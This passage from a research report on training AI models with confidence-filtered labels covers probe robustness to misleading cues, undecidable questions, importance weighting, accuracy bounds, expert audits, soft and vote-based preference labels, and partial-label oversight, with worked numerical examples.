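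The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy with unusual punctuation, and within two points with a change of tense. These figures describe the methods as a group, so the probe trained on easy data may have lost more or less accuracy.

Two other tests used cues that occur naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the model was asked whether a statement was factually correct, the easy-data probe's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. The same was true of every other method except some that combined many probes. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the model was asked whether a comment was sexually explicit,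 the probe's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods respond to whichever feature is most prominent in the model's internal activity. On LIAR, missing knowledge may also contribute. The eight-billion-parameter model in this test could often recognise a statement's politics from its wording, but checking a politician's claim may require facts the model lacks. Either way, correct labels on number comparisons did not ensure that the probe would answer the question in the prompt. The misleading cue in the professor test is a person's opinion, so that test also relates to the worry that a student will learn what a person would say instead of what is true.

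### Questions without a correct answer

Some items that a confidence filter drops may have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when a student is given such items by mixing GSM8K solutions with claims about what political policy should be. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims in between.

Their measure compares how widely the scores vary on the two kinds of item:

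relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X).

Here G is the set of scores on mathematics, and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores on political claims. If a method scores half the solutions 1 and the other half −1, and scores every political claim 0, its relative confidence is 100%. If it scores the political claims the same way as the solutions, its relative confidence is 50%.

Every method based on easy data or on no labels, including the easy-data probe, scored below 60%, though some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. If the average scores on the two kinds of item are equal, a score of 60% means the variance on political claims is two-thirds of the variance on mathematics. So a method can perform well on questions that have answers and still produce confident verdicts on questions that have none.

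Part of the result may come from the artificial mixture. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, explains that some methods without labels had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which also lowers the measure. Other methods treated political claims as ordinary factual ones. One method that repeatedly relabelled its own examples ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

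A probe trained on correctly labeled mathematical solutions and on political claims labeled as halfway between true and false did much better. Its training included examples of claims that deserve a middling score, which a student trained only on a confident subset never sees. The student's high confidence on an excluded case is therefore weak evidence that it knows the answer.

The study did not test students fine-tuned on easy data, and it did not let models reason step by step before answering, so its results do not overturn Sun and colleagues' findings about mathematics. But they do show that a good score on GSM8K is poor evidence of how a method will behave on tasks with misleading cues or undecidable questions.

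### Checking transfer when nobody knows the answers

All of these experiments rely on known answers, so a developer whose task has none must assume that the student will behave as it did on benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem using two terms: the "true task", which the system is meant to perform, and the "training proxy", a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

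A student could become very good at the proxy by learning how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty reliably, this skill may help little in designing a better test. When training cases are filtered by confidence, the cases supervisors judge confidently are the proxy, and the excluded cases make up most of the true task.

One of the two ways forward that Bowkis and colleagues suggest is to learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a proxy will work, without having to judge the true task. Such predictions do not seem dependable yet, because the studies of difficulty conflict, with results that changed with the measure of difficulty, the starting model and the training method. A trend could also stop holding beyond the range anyone has tested.

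The other way is to break the true task into parts that people can check, the alternative mentioned at the start. A developer with a good method for this could use it to train the student directly, but Bowkis and colleagues note that training on the proxy and using the more demanding method only to check the result may be more efficient. However, some of the parts may themselves require difficult judgements, so the check could share the weaknesses of the original labels.

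To study proxies in the meantime, they recommend tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Non-experts could supply the supervision, and experts' answers would show whether it carried over. They also suggest research problems that people solved after the student's training data ended. Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both acknowledge that their models may have seen the test questions in pretraining, and using newer problems would address this. If a model has memorised the answers to hard questions, a few easy examples may be enough to make it repeat those answers, which would look like transfer.

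Completed research is still a selected sample, though, because it includes only questions that people eventually settled. A student could do well on those and still fail on the ones that remain open.

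## Ways to correct or measure the bias, and how well they work

A confidence filter removes items from training, but the developer still has those items, the supervisors' confidence in each one and often several people's votes. The developer can use these to try to restore the original mix of cases, or to keep doubtful items in training without treating their labels as certain. Measuring how well the trained model does on the excluded cases usually requires new labels as well.

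### Giving rare items more weight

Importance weighting makes an item count for more if the filter rarely keeps items of its kind. If one in ten passes, each one that does pass stands for ten. In the earlier notation,

p(x) = p(x | kept) × E[π(X)] / π(x),

so weighting each kept item by 1/π(x) restores the pool's mix. The developer can estimate π(x) without correct labels for the excluded cases. Because there is a confidence rating for every item, a model can learn to predict from the text whether people felt sure.

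In the polish example, the filter kept 450 answers whose polish matched their correctness and 50 where the two conflicted. Answers in the first group had a 0.9 chance of passing and those in the second had a 0.1 chance, so their weights are 1/0.9 (about 1.11) and 1/0.1 (10). Each group then has a total weight of 500, equal to its size in the pool. A model that judges by polish alone scores 90% on the unweighted answers but 50% on the weighted ones, which is its true accuracy on the pool.

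The cost is precision, since half the total weight now rests on 50 answers. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise average:

(Σw)² / Σw² = (450/0.9 + 50/0.1)² / (450/0.9² + 50/0.1²) = 1,000² / 5,556 ≈ 180.

The 500 kept answers therefore have an effective sample size of about 180. If people were sure about only 1% of the conflicting answers, five would be kept, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to about 20. If people were never sure about the conflicting answers, π(x) would be zero for them and weighting could not correct for their absence.

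The calculation also assumes that the model estimating π(x) can distinguish matching answers from conflicting ones, which requires some ability to recognise correctness. A model that could detect only polish would estimate that the filter kept half the polished answers and half the unpolished ones, so it would give every answer a weight of 2 and leave the mix as skewed as before.

People's doubt can be hard to predict from text. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict how far six annotators would agree on whether a post was sexist. The best model's predictions correlated with actual agreement at 0.351 overall, 0.443 for English posts and 0.231 for Spanish posts. Some of the error is unavoidable because agreement among six people is partly luck. In the polish example, even the exact probabilities would correlate at only 0.8 with which answers passed. Still, weights based on predictions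 this weak would probably remove only part of the bias, and less for Spanish posts.

Weighting can also magnify confident mistakes. Suppose, as before, that people confidently mislabel half of the 50 conflicting answers. Those 25 wrong labels are 5% of the kept labels, but each has a weight of 10, so they make up 25% of the total weight. The true rule and the polish rule still fit the labels equally well.

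### Why weights can lose their effect in training

A simple model that cannot fit all its training items has to get some wrong, and weighting the items influences which ones. A large neural network can often fit every training label, and when it does, it doesn't face this trade-off.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested how much these weights affect deep networks. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different class weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values. The effect of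 weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

Their explanation draws on earlier proofs about simpler, linear models. Once such a model separates the classes, further training moves its boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between them. That position depends on where the training items lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a fuller theoretical account of the effect.

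L2 regularization, which penalises large values in the network, restored some of the importance weights' influence, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A developer could therefore add an L2 penalty, but its strength would determine how much the importance weights mattered, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to set it.

They weighted items by class, but correcting a confidence filter requires weights that vary with the input. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style project, tried weights for covariate shift and found little difference in accuracy. This result adds little evidence, because its networks did poorly on the test images with or without the shift, and its authors suspect that their data were unsuitable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine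 Learning* (2024) describes possible alternatives, including methods in which a network learns the weights.

Weights can still be useful in testing, because a weighted test score does not depend on how training responds to weights. If the developer can estimate π(x) well and the labels are right, weighting held-out items from the confident subset can show that a student model relies on polish, even if training with those weights would not have fixed the problem.

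### What a score on the kept items implies about the pool

Without weights, a test on the confident subset leaves a wide range of possible accuracies. Suppose a student scores 90% on the kept half of the polish example, and write a for its unknown accuracy on the excluded half. Its accuracy on the pool is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × a.

Since a can be anything from 0% to 100%, the pool accuracy can be anything from 45% to 95%. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds like these for problems such as surveys that some people do not answer. The width of the range equals the share of excluded cases, so testing on a larger number of confidently judged items cannot narrow it. Wrong labels widen the range. If 5% of the labels on the kept half were wrong, the student's true accuracy there could be between 85% and 95%, and the range for the pool would be 42.5% to 97.5%.

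A developer can narrow the range by making assumptions, but the conclusion is then only as good as those assumptions. Even an assumption that seems safe can be wrong. Assuming that the student does at least as well as a coin flip on the excluded half would raise the lower limit to 70%, but a student that judges by polish is right on only 10% of that half, and its true pool accuracy is 50%, below that limit. It is more plausible to assume that the student does no better on excluded cases than on kept ones, since excluded cases tend to be harder. This lowers the upper limit to 90% but doesn't rule out the worst outcomes.

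### Auditing a random sample of excluded cases

A few expert labels can narrow the range much more. Suppose experts label 100 excluded answers drawn at random, and the student is right on 10 of them. Its accuracy on the excluded half is then about 10%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 6 percentage points.

The model's accuracy on the pool is about 50%, give or take three points, because the excluded cases are half of the pool. The audit has narrowed the range from 50 points to about six. The precision depends on the number of audited answers and barely on the pool's size, so 100 labels would give almost the same precision for a pool of a million.

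The sample must be random, and the experts must label all of it. If they can skip answers they are unsure about, the audit will again select for confident judgments. Suppose they label only 60 of the 100, and the student is right on 6 of those. It could be right on anywhere from 6 to 46 of the full sample, so its pool accuracy could be between 48% and 68%, before allowing for sampling error.

Expert mistakes also distort the result. If the experts made random errors on 10% of the answers, a student who was actually right 10% of the time would appear to be right 18% of the time. Errors the experts share with the student distort it more. If the experts, like the student, judged by polish, the student would appear to be right every time.

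The audited answers can also help in training, as a few correct labels from the dropped band did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But the developer can't use the same answers for both training and an unbiased test. If no expert can judge the excluded cases, the developer can't audit them, and the wide range remains.

### Recording the split of votes

Developers can also avoid changing the mix of agreed and disputed items. If they need a smaller training set, they can keep the pool's proportions, as Wang and colleagues did in the control described earlier. Those who can train on the whole pool can use soft labels, which record how people's votes divided. If three of five reviewers call an answer correct, training pushes the model towards a probability of 60% instead of 100%. Every item stays in the training set, so there is no gap in overlap to correct.

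In the polish example, soft labels keep the evidence from the excluded conflicting answers, which helps only if most reviewers judge those answers correctly. If polish misleads most of them, soft labels are less certain than majority labels but still push the student in the wrong direction.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested soft labels on 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles. They collected about 51 judgements of each image, then trained eight kinds of network on either the full split of votes (the soft label) or a single official label. On new images of the same kind, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On images from related categories, such as zebras in place of horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when wrong and only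 slightly less confident when right.

Single labels drawn at random from people's votes can help a network as much as soft labels, which give the fraction of votes for each category. In a follow-up, the researchers further trained networks that had already learned from official labels. On a separate set of test images, DenseNet had an error score of 0.51 after further training on official labels, and 0.40 after training on either soft labels or the randomly drawn ones (lower is better). Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels without using any votes, reached 0.43. It therefore gave DenseNet most of the gain without requiring more people to label images, but it did not help another network, PyramidNet, on these images.

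Few developers can afford 51 judgements per item. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues found in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* that soft labels also worked on several other tasks, but the results of their wider comparison (2021) depended heavily on the dataset. When each item had many judgements from good annotators, soft labels alone beat majority labels and even expert ones. Otherwise, combining soft labels with expert labels generally gave the most accurate predictions. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) proposed one such combination, in which a network learns to predict the standard label and, as a second task, the split of votes.

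### Using vote counts in preference training

A split of three to two is weaker evidence than one of 60 to 40, although the proportions are the same. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, take this into account when training on pairs of replies. If v₁ people prefer the first reply and v₂ prefer the second, their target probability for the first is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where c controls how strongly the formula pulls small vote counts towards an even split. With c = 1, the value they used, three votes to two gives a target of 57%, and five to none gives 86%. Ordinary DPO would use 100% for both.

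The test used Reddit comments, with readers' scores as vote counts. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred each trained model's replies to those of the same model before preference training. The second row comes from a method that softens every label equally, as if each had a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Training labels | LLaMA 7B, Reddit prompts | LLaMA 7B, other prompts | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit prompts | Pythia 2.8B, other prompts |
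|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference | 42.1% | 32.7% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Equal softening | 48.4% | 52.1% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Softening based on votes | 51.8% | 55.4% | 53.4% | 57.1% |

On LLaMA, vote-based softening did far better than ordinary training, but softening all labels equally achieved most of that gain without vote counts. On Pythia, equal softening did worse than ordinary training, and vote-based softening improved on it by about one point or less, well within the margin of error. Knowing which labels to soften seems to help, but much of the benefit on LLaMA probably came from countering a general problem with DPO, which can widen the gap between two replies without limit.

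Cho and colleagues also used GPT-4 scores in place of votes. Pythia's win rate rose from 50.1% to 57.4% on prompts like its training data. On other prompts it rose from 53.9% to 56.9%, but after an adjustment for reply length, ordinary DPO was ahead, 58.1% to 56.6%. The version they published in 2026 extends the method to reward models.

Other results on soft preference labels are also mixed. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a simple form of softening raised the win rate over ordinary DPO by 2.8 points on summaries and 1.7 points on harmlessness, but lowered it by 1.4 points on helpfulness. The paper's own method, which changes how the soft labels enter the training formula, beat ordinary DPO on all three by 1.1 to 3.1 points.

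When people cannot tell which of two outputs is better, developers can record a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO to allow ties as an outcome. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse, but adding the same pairs as explicit ties did not. Recording ties therefore lets developers keep these pairs without that loss, though this doesn't show that the models learn anything useful from them.

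Most of these experiments compare soft labels with majority labels on the same items. These comparisons show that soft labels can work better when disputed items are kept, but they don't test whether keeping those items is better than filtering them out.

### Predicting votes with a language model

A developer with only one label per item might ask a language model how other people would have labeled it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

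Stronger reasoning did not reliably help. On items where annotators were closely divided, models that had learned to reason by training on problems with a single checkable answer estimated the split better than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that this training is poorly suited to tasks with several reasonable answers. The chat models usually did better on the closely divided items when they reasoned step by step.

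In 98% of comparisons on the same divided items, asking a model to state a percentage gave a better estimate of human disagreement than sampling ten answers and counting them. A developer who treated a model's repeated answers as if they came from ten different annotators would therefore usually get a worse estimate.

### Learning from experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert can identify the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

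Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, at least three, and one expert for each. For every question, the developer picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's answer is the right one. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer, with every wrong answer equally likely to be the one ruled out. A student that is wrong will therefore have chosen the ruled-out answer with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the student avoids the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is

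A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a student that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

The developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A partial labels to match the precision of one ordinary label, where K is the number of options and A is the student's accuracy. The method is therefore less efficient when there are more options or the student is wrong more often. It takes about four partial labels with four options and a student that is right 70% of the time, but 71 with 16 options and a student that is right 20% of the time.

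Yin and colleagues' tests show the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, 300 partial labels gave an average estimate of 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from all the available correct labels. But a single estimate was typically off by about 8 points, compared with 2.4 points when using 300 ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, estimates were typically off by more than 16 points, too much to be useful. Combining partial labels with ordinary ones usually gave more precise estimates than ordinary labels alone.

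The researchers generated the experts' answers from the known correct ones, so these tests check the mathematics but not whether real experts would be right. Choosing experts at random also matters. If experts volunteered only the exclusions they found easy, they might rule out only answers the student would never choose. The formula would then give the student's accuracy as 100% even if it was really 70%. Letting experts decline to answer could cause a similar bias.

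Partial labels can also guide an automatic search for better AI agents. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate designs, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. That comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the automatic search.

The only options in the polish example are right and wrong, so ruling one out settles the question and partial labels add nothing. Some open-ended tasks do have a set of options suited to partial labels. For example, when a large software service fails, engineers may be able to rule out their own component even if nobody knows where the fault is.

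### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Overlap, and a model that can predict people's confidence from the text | Confident mistakes, reasons for doubt that the model cannot detect, or a network that fits every label |
| Bounds | The filter's coverage and a score on correctly labelled kept items | Low coverage, which makes the range too wide to be useful |
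| Audit | Experts who can label every item in a random sample of excluded cases | Experts who skip items or share the student's mistakes |
| Soft labels | Several annotators for each item | A mistake that most annotators share |
| Partial labels | Questions with at least three options, and experts who can reliably rule one out | Exclusions that are not random, or too many options |

In this report's first worked example, reviewers are never sure about 900 of the 1,000 answers and judge them no better than chance. Weighting cannot restore those answers, and soft labels would mostly record even splits. If experts can judge a random 100 of the 900, an audit will show how the student does on the rest. If no expert can judge them, a student that scores 95% on the clear answers could be right on anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5% of the pool.
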